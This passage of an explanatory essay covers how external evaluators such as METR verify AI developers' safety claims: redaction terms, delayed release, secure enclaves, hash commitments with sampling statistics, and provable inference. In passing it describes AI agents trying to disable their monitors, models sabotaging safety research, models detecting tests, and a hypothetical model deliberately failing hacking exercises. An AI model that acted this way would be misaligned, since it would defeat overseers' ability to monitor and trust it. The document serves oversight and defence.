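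Anthropic doesn't pay METR, which refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). It pays Accenture, its other embedded evaluator. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic would prefer the money to come from governments or a fund with many contributors, but is paying Accenture directly because neither source exists yet. METR can afford to refuse because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. An evaluator without such donors would have to either take the developer's money or not take part.

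Anthropic compares METR's team to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. The comparison only partly fits, because examiners work for a government that can order a bank to change, whereas Anthropic admitted METR voluntarily. METR also publishes its findings, while US law keeps most of what examiners find secret.

### The right to say that something is missing

METR published its approach to risk assessments on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. The approach included the right METR used in November to say whether a company made cuts and whether any finding depended significantly on them. Readers need both statements, because if they know only that Anthropic made cuts, they can't tell whether it removed a codename or the main evidence, and if they know only that METR's conclusions stand, they can't tell how much of the reasoning is missing.

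METR had done something like this before it had a general policy. After its evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, a reader asked what OpenAI had removed. Lucas Sato, a METR researcher, replied that it was some wording about OpenAI's written assurances, longer extracts from reasoning traces, and background on an interim report, and that none of it had affected the conclusions. His list revealed almost nothing of the removed material, but it could reassure a reader who had suspected a cover-up.

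The difference between this and a veto is clearest in two METR reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, published on 20 October and 5 November. Anthropic commissioned the October review under the older terms but used neither its veto nor its right to redact, even though the review was critical. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards. It doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk.

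In the same review, METR wrote that it had changed its mind after reading the private version of the risk report, which described real cases of worrying behaviour and how Anthropic's monitors had responded. METR now thought the monitors were weaker than the public text suggested, and that two ways in which models could sabotage safety research were riskier. It recommended that Anthropic publish four of the things it had removed. Readers know that METR found the public version more favourable than the full one only because Anthropic chose not to use its veto.

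Vetoes can mislead the public, because people see only the reviews that survive. Suppose a company commissions five reviews and blocks the two it dislikes. The public then reads three fairly favourable reviews, each of which can truthfully state that the company changed nothing. A veto is also harder to detect than a redaction, which the evaluator can point out, because a blocked review leaves no trace unless someone breaks the contract.

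For the November review, METR could describe every cut that mattered to its conclusions. In its longer report of the same day, METR used the new right to tell readers that Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence. Anthropic could still redact any non-public information from both documents. The terms it announced in October for the embedded team are narrower, as this comparison shows:

| Agreement | What the company can do to the published text | What METR can say about it |
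|---|---|---|
| Four-company exercise | Remove or anonymise non-public facts, or withdraw before approving any | METR noted only the cuts it thought highly relevant |
| Review of 20 October | Block it, or cut any part | METR stated the terms and that Anthropic had cut nothing |
| Reports of 5 November | Cut any non-public information | Whether the company made cuts, and whether findings depended on them |
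| Employee-like access | Cut only information in categories agreed in advance | Also whether METR thinks the cuts were justified |

In the last row's agreement, Anthropic decides what falls within the categories. One of them, according to 春夏冬, covers text that reproduces confidential intellectual property, so a company that defines its intellectual property broadly could remove nearly as much as before. But METR is free to say publicly that a cut wasn't justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the missing information, and that would restrain the company (Anthropic, quoted in Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). Under these terms, a report like November's could include METR's opinion of the company's reason for its cuts.

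METR would have to be willing to give that opinion about a company whose offices it works in. It may not be, since it admits that it pushed back on few redactions in the four-company exercise. An easy improvement would be to require METR to rate every important redaction as justified, doubtful or unjustified. A rating of "unjustified" would then look less like an attack.

### Delays, intermediaries and confidential copies

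Developers could also let more people see the evidence without publishing it all at once. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* summarises a METR proposal that developers share sensitive information in tiers, with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. METR acknowledged that such rules could discourage developers from looking for risks, and that competitive information could leak.

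A trusted intermediary would collect information from several companies and pass on only what is safe to share. For example, four developers could each tell it how much AI has sped up their research, and it could publish the average, say 1.7. A government deciding whether to slow the industry down would learn something useful, and no company would have to publish its own figure. But averaging only four figures gives little protection, because a developer whose own figure is 2.0 can work out that the other three average 1.6. The intermediary could publish a rounded range instead, but that would be less useful to everyone, including the government. Cotra, who would like companies to learn from one another's safety work, says that people have tried private evidence-sharing between labs and found it very difficult.

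Giving governments confidential copies is the least novel idea, since companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice already send full model reports to the AI Office. A confidential copy doesn't help rivals, and it adds little risk of theft if the regulator is careful. Staff may speak more openly to an evaluator who can't fine their employer, which is a reason to keep independent evaluators even where governments have access, but it doesn't justify excluding regulators. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, covering their funding, access and independence, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

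Delayed release would help the public most, but no major developer seems to have agreed to it with an evaluator. Banking also has a precedent for this. US law requires the Federal Reserve to name the banks that borrow from its discount window, which lends to banks that need cash, about two years after they borrow. Publishing the names immediately might start a run on a bank that was only briefly short of cash. After two years the news is harmless, and people can still judge whether the Fed lent sensibly.

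For an AI report, the evaluator could write the full version immediately, and the company could attach a release date to each passage it wanted to hold back. A forecast about an unreleased model could come out soon after the model did, and a description of a hole in a safeguard could come out once the company had fixed it. At the pace of improvement that Bucknall and colleagues cite, today's best training method would need about four times as much computing power as the newest one in 16 months, so a rival would have little use for it by then. Correct instructions for making a weapon should never be released.

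A release date would also discourage bad redactions, because a company gains less by removing an embarrassing sentence if everybody will read it the next year, along with the company's reason for removing it. Somebody neutral would have to rule on requests to postpone the date, or companies would postpone it forever. Delayed release also doesn't help with urgent questions. If Anthropic's research really has doubled in speed, legislators who got the evidence in late 2027 might learn of a danger too late to do much about it.

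### Cotra's objection

All these agreements, apart from delayed release, leave the public relying on someone else's reading of the evidence. Cotra objected to this in September, a few weeks before Anthropic's announcement. She thinks the focus on outsiders "verifying" safety claims is misplaced, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute, and no company's claims cover all the important questions. She thinks the field needs much more concrete evidence, and that evaluators should publish as much of it as they can.

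She accepts that outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but she doesn't think they should have to trust evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. The distinction is useful here because almost nobody doubts that METR read the documents it describes, but whether those documents imply a doubling of pace is a matter of judgement.

Cotra gives three benefits of publishing. First, companies could copy each other's safety methods. Sharing detailed information privately with a competitor is legally and socially awkward, so companies learn about rivals' work mainly from public documents. Researchers at AI companies read one another's risk reports for practical ideas about alignment training or monitoring, but these documents are usually too general to help much. Second, scientists outside the companies could help set standards. A catastrophe would harm them as much as anyone,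 but they gain less than company employees do from moving fast, so they would probably strike a different balance between speed and safety. Third, people could judge the evaluators. If evaluators had to show their methods and evidence, a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one.

Bank supervision supports her position more than Anthropic's. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 open findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks, according to the Fed's own review. The supervisors had plenty of access, but that alone didn't prevent the failure. Depositors couldn't know what the supervisors had found, though publishing the findings might not have helped, since it could have caused the run earlier.

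Anthropic replies that some of the evidence would help malicious actors or competitors. Cotra partly agrees, and says that redactions to protect intellectual property make perfect transparency impossible. They disagree about how much to hold back because Cotra wants rivals to copy what they read, and Anthropic fears that they will. Both can be right, because they have different material in mind. If a competitor copies Anthropic's way of catching misbehaving agents, everyone is safer, including Anthropic, but copying its way of automating research speeds up the race. A few methods do both, since a company with better monitoring can trust its agents with more work. Even so, the fear of accelerating rivals is a poor reason to hide how often a monitor fails.

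A better reply is that companies show more when they know most of it will stay private. Suppose a developer has 100 documents that bear on a risk. Under a confidential agreement, METR might read 80 and be able to describe 25. If METR had to publish whatever it read, the developer might hand over only 30. Outsiders would then see five more documents, but nobody independent would have read the other 70, which probably include the worst ones. Cotra asks for as much evidence as possible, not for a rule that strict, and she wouldn't want METR to lose access to the 80 either. Her argument is better understood as a case for letting METR describe more than 25 of them.

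Several evaluators could also examine the same material. Anthropic says it eventually wants more than one at its highest level, each publishing its own analysis. If three teams read the same records and estimated the change in pace at 1.4, 2 and 2.1, readers would learn how much the estimate depends on judgement without seeing the records. This works only if the teams are good and don't share the same assumptions. They would also need to publish their methods in some detail, which is most of what Cotra says evaluators should be judged on. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said inconsistent methods make evaluators' results hard to compare. Critics quoted by IT之家 cite the failures of the auditing industry and want stronger government oversight instead. The comparison with auditors applies less to METR than to a firm like Accenture, which is paid by the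 companies it evaluates, as accounting firms are.

METR's reports show where Cotra's standard is practical. For its investigation of the Hugging Face hack, METR read thousands of logs on laptops that OpenAI had provided. It published an appendix on its methods, though not its prompts or code, and Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the evidence about as well as she can. METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic, published about ten weeks later, falls well short of that standard. The reports differ mostly because of their subjects. A record of how agents broke into a website may be embarrassing, but it contains little that would help a rival train a better model. Developers could agree in advance to publish that kind of evidence almost in full once they had fixed the weaknesses, and argue over redactions only when the evidence concerns how they train their models.

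## Can an evaluator check a claim without seeing the secret?

The agreements in use so far let a trusted person read the secret, then limit what that person may pass on. Four technical methods could let an evaluator check some claims while seeing little or none of the secret. The evaluator can run a program on the developer's data and get back only totals. Both sides can put their material into a sealed computer. The developer can lock in its records in advance with a digital fingerprint. It can also prove mathematically that it did a calculation correctly.

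### Evaluators have secrets too

Bucknall and colleagues describe a "mutual privacy" problem, in which each side needs something that the other wants to hide. An evaluator's test questions lose their value if the developer sees them, because the developer could train its next model on them, even by accident. They cite Volkswagen, whose cars detected official emissions tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran their pollution controls properly only during those tests. An AI developer wouldn't need to build in a way to detect tests, because it usually knows when one is happening and runs the model itself.

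Evaluators mostly reach a model through the developer's own servers, so the developer could read every question. Some developers promise certain customers not to keep records, but an evaluator can't check whether they do. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set and withheld their fully private puzzles.

Hiding the test from the developer can also make it less effective. After METR tested an Anthropic model in 2023, Anthropic said it could have helped METR find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about METR's approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer could instead give the evaluator more information about the model, which would keep the evaluator independent.

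### Sending a program to the data

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, describes a test of how much harmful material a private training dataset contained. It used PySyft, open-source software from the nonprofit OpenMined. This kind of test works roughly as follows:

1. The developer gives the evaluator mock data, meaning invented records in the same format as the real ones.
2. The evaluator uses the mock data to write a program, for instance one that counts documents about growing viruses.
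3. The developer reads the program to make sure it copies nothing out, then runs it on the real data.
4. The evaluator gets a total, such as 4,120 documents out of 10 million.

Even totals can reveal information about a single file. If an evaluator asks for the count in the whole dataset and then for the count in everything except one file, the difference is the count for that file. The developer can limit the number of questions or add a small random error to each answer. The second technique, called differential privacy, is one of several that OpenMined's software combines, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025).

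This method protects the developer much better than the evaluator. The developer sees exactly what the evaluator is looking for, and a dishonest developer could run the program on a cleaned-up copy of the data.

### A sealed computer

A secure enclave is a part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. The processor encrypts everything in the enclave's memory. It can also use a key that the manufacturer built into the chip to sign a statement identifying the program the enclave is running. A remote user can check that signature before sending any data to the enclave.

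In Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, the enclave runs a safety test in four steps:

1. The enclave starts a program whose code is public, and the chip signs a statement identifying it.
2. The developer and the evaluator check the statement. The developer then sends the model and the evaluator sends the test, each encrypted so that only the enclave can open it.
3. The enclave runs the test and produces one overall score. It releases nothing else, so the test program can't carry off the model.
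4. The chip signs a statement tying the score to that model and that test, and the enclave publishes it.

The prototype was slow, mainly because its enclave had no graphics chip. It ran a small Llama model at 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. At the prototype's speed, 7,280 reasoning traces as long as those of DeepSeek's R1 would take one machine about nine months. Schnabl and colleagues think a version on newer graphics chips could run for as little as five times the normal price.

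OpenMined tested this in a small 2024 pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, described in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The pilot ran on Nvidia's H100 graphics chips and used only public material, with the old model GPT-2 standing in for Anthropic's own, so no secrets were at stake.

The first test with real secrets came in August 2026. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports that Google put Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models, into an enclave on an H100. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested it with private prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute then used its own private prompts to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights,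 and Google couldn't see the prompts or the responses. Google's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares hiding the prompts to keeping a student from seeing the exam questions early.

Google picked an easy first case, since anyone could already use the model and the evaluators worked from prepared lists of prompts. The enclave was also in Google's cloud, so the evaluators depended on Nvidia's chips, and probably to some extent on Google's cloud business, to keep their prompts from Google's AI researchers. They could ask for another company's cloud, but then Google would have to trust that company's machines with its weights.

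Somebody always has to trust the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on chips from several makers, so that each party can choose which result to believe. But this creates more ways for the secrets to leak, because a flaw in any one chip could expose both the model and the test.

If an enclave also keeps the evaluator's prompts secret, a developer that provides a model without its safeguards can't record the requests to catch misuse. Releasing only scores from the enclave mostly solves this and prevents anyone from training a rival model on exported traces, but it also prevents the evaluator from reading the traces.

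The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is working with OpenMined on these methods, according to *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* (Collins, 2026). In July, NIST (2026) announced a closed test environment where developers can volunteer models for testing on data they haven't seen. This protects the test, but developers presumably have to trust NIST with the model.

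### Fixing the records in advance

A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters that works as its fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters whether the file is one word or a million pages. Changing a single comma gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string.

A developer can therefore publish the fingerprint of a document without revealing the document. If it later shows the document to an evaluator, the evaluator can compute the fingerprint again, and a match means that nobody has altered the text since. If the secret is very short, the developer has to add random characters before fingerprinting it, because otherwise anyone could fingerprint "yes" and "no" and see which one matches. For a large collection, the developer fingerprints each file, combines the fingerprints in pairs,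 fingerprints each pair, and repeats the process until one fingerprint is left. The developer can then prove that a particular file belongs to a collection of 100,000 by showing only 17 other fingerprints.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a company's AI agents try to switch off the software that monitors them. The company has 100,000 transcripts from the past month and doesn't want them to leave the building. The two sides could agree on this procedure:

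1. The company gives the evaluator one fingerprint for the whole collection.
2. The evaluator picks 300 transcripts at random.
3. The evaluator reads them at the company's office and checks that each belongs to the fingerprinted collection.

The order matters. If the evaluator picked the 300 first, the company could clean them up before making the fingerprint.

Say that none of the 300 transcripts shows an agent trying to switch off its monitoring. Call the true share of bad transcripts p. One random transcript is clean with probability 1 − p, so all 300 are clean with probability (1 − p)^300. If p were 5%, that would happen about once in five million tries, so the evaluator can rule out 5%. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set the probability to 5%, the usual cut-off:

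(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

1 − p = 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.990

p ≈ 0.01

So the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. If it were 1% or higher, a clean sample would turn up no more than about one time in 20. For any clean sample, dividing 3 by the number of transcripts read gives the approximate upper limit. The size of the collection hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

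A clean sample is still compatible with hundreds of attempts to switch off monitoring, because 1% of 100,000 transcripts is 1,000. To lower the ceiling to 0.1%, the evaluator would have to read 3,000 transcripts, which would take 500 hours at ten minutes each. The calculation also assumes that the evaluator recognises the behaviour. If they notice only half of the bad transcripts, the 1% ceiling doubles to about 2%.

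The bigger problem is that transcripts can go missing before the company makes the fingerprint. Suppose that 2,000 of the 100,000 transcripts are bad. If the company fingerprints all of them, a sample of 300 will miss every bad one only about 0.2% of the time. But if the company deletes the 2,000 first and fingerprints the remaining 98,000, the evaluator will always find 300 clean transcripts, and every fingerprint will match. The evaluator will correctly conclude that less than 1% of the collection is bad, even though 2% of the original transcripts were. This can also happen without dishonesty. If the company's software discards sessions that crash, and agents that attack the monitoring often cause crashes, many of the worst transcripts will be missing from the collection.

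The evaluator can make deletion harder to hide. If the company publishes a new fingerprint every hour, it has only an hour to find and remove bad transcripts, though an automatic monitor might manage that. The evaluator can also compare the number of transcripts with the company's usage records, and would notice if the records showed 100,000 sessions but the collection held 98,000. Or it could tell a few agents to misbehave and check that their transcripts appear in the collection. These checks don't prove that the collection is complete, but a cheating company would have to falsify several records consistently.

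Fingerprints could also make redactions easier to check. If Anthropic had published a fingerprint of each passage it removed from METR's November report, anyone could confirm that a passage was the original text whenever it became public. Published fingerprints would also show whether a developer had changed the unredacted safety documents that California makes it keep. Developers could publish them with almost no effort and without revealing any of the hidden text.

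### Proving a calculation

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. In the usual illustration, a colour-blind man has two balls, one red and one green, that look the same to him. He shows them to a friend, puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. A friend who can see the colours is always right, while one who is guessing is right half the time and has about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers the man knows that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

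Cryptographers can do something similar with calculations. The prover fingerprints the inputs and intermediate steps, mixing in random numbers to hide them, then answers random challenges that a false calculation would almost certainly fail. In many systems a hash function generates the challenges, so the prover can write the proof alone and anybody can check it later.

In 2025, Anthropic told METR privately how much its effective computing power had grown between models. It could instead have published fingerprints of the two figures, with a proof that the second was less than three times the first, if that was true. A proof that simple takes a computer well under a second. Readers would know that the ratio held for the fingerprinted figures, but not whether the figures were right. METR would still have had to compare them with Anthropic's records.

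Proving what a language model did is much harder, because generating each word takes billions of multiplications. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) still described the best zero-knowledge methods as thousands of times slower than running the model.

In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a much faster prototype called FlashProve. The developer publishes a fingerprint of its model's weights, and each reply comes with a proof that a model with those weights produced it. Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives these figures:

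| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Fingerprinting the weights, once per model | About 39 minutes, enough for roughly 16 million requests |
| Proving replies | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 |
| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | About 19 MB |
| Checking that proof | About 17 seconds on an ordinary processor |
| Extra chip time compared with just running the model | About 72 times on average, and 94 times at the heaviest load |

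Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

Evaluators could use this to check which version of a model they tested, without relying on the developer to number its versions honestly. With FlashProve, an evaluator could collect proofs during a test in May and more from the public product in June. If the weights had the same fingerprint both times, the developer hadn't swapped the model. No company will use 72 times the chip time to prove every reply, but it could prove 300 replies that outsiders pick at random after receiving them. If all 300 proofs were valid, fewer than about 1% of the replies came from a different model, by the same arithmetic as for the transcripts.

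FlashProve has several weaknesses. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that it proves a whole-number version of the model, while companies run their models with rounded decimals. The two versions can diverge in long replies, and then even an honest company can't produce a proof. Anthropic's published speeds are for requests of 1,024 tokens, but reasoning traces can be several times as long. Pogorelec adds that Anthropic won't promise that its paper, machine-checked protocol and running code all agree.

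Song's alternative checks k randomly chosen pieces of the real calculation. If a company does a share σ of the work wrongly, the chance of catching it is 1 − (1 − σ)^k. By default, the method tolerates errors in just under half of the work, on the theory that swapping in a cheaper model would make nearly all of it wrong. Lowering the limit to 10% takes 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much computing. So far Song has proved complete replies only for fairly small models.

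*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster but less certain method, which fingerprints the whole calculation and reveals random parts of it. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the fingerprinting took 5.8 milliseconds, while an older system needed 388 seconds for a full zero-knowledge proof. But revealing parts of the calculation exposes some of the weights, which a developer with a secret model wouldn't accept.

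Researchers are starting to prove facts about training too. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models of up to 13 billion parameters, but Maverick is about 30 times that size. An evaluator can't yet get proof of whether a company trained its newest model on certain data.

These proofs also show only which weights produced an answer. A company could put a stricter filter around the same weights during the test. A model that detects a test can also behave well in it and badly elsewhere, and every reply would still have a valid proof.

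### What each method could replace

| Withheld item | Method | What the evaluator could learn | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The evaluator's program, run by the developer | How much covers dangerous topics, or whether a test leaked into it | Whether the program ran on all the data |
| An unreleased or unfiltered model | Secure enclave | Its score on a secret test | Why it got that score |
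| A safeguard's design | Secure enclave | What share of the evaluator's secret attacks it stops | Whether a cleverer attack would work |
| Transcripts of internal use | Fingerprint and random reading | A ceiling on how often something happens | Whether any transcripts are missing |
| Which version was tested | Provable inference | Whether the public gets the same weights | What filters surround them |
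| Computing power and other figures | Fingerprint and a small proof | Whether a ratio stays below a limit | Whether the figures are true |
| Redacted passages | Fingerprint | Whether the text released later is the original | What it says until then |
| Interviews with staff | None | | |

All of these methods need a question fixed in advance, so they suit routine checks much better than investigations. In the hypothetical case of the model that solved 12 of 100 hacking exercises, an enclave would have returned the number 12 and withheld the traces that explained it. The evaluator could have had a second model read the traces inside the enclave and count how many showed deliberate failure. That would probably have caught the 30 answers the first model got wrong on purpose, but only if the evaluator had thought to look for them.

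METR's team at Anthropic could ask a new question whenever an answer surprised it. For instance, a proof could have confirmed the date a model became available to most staff, but only after somebody had realised the date mattered.
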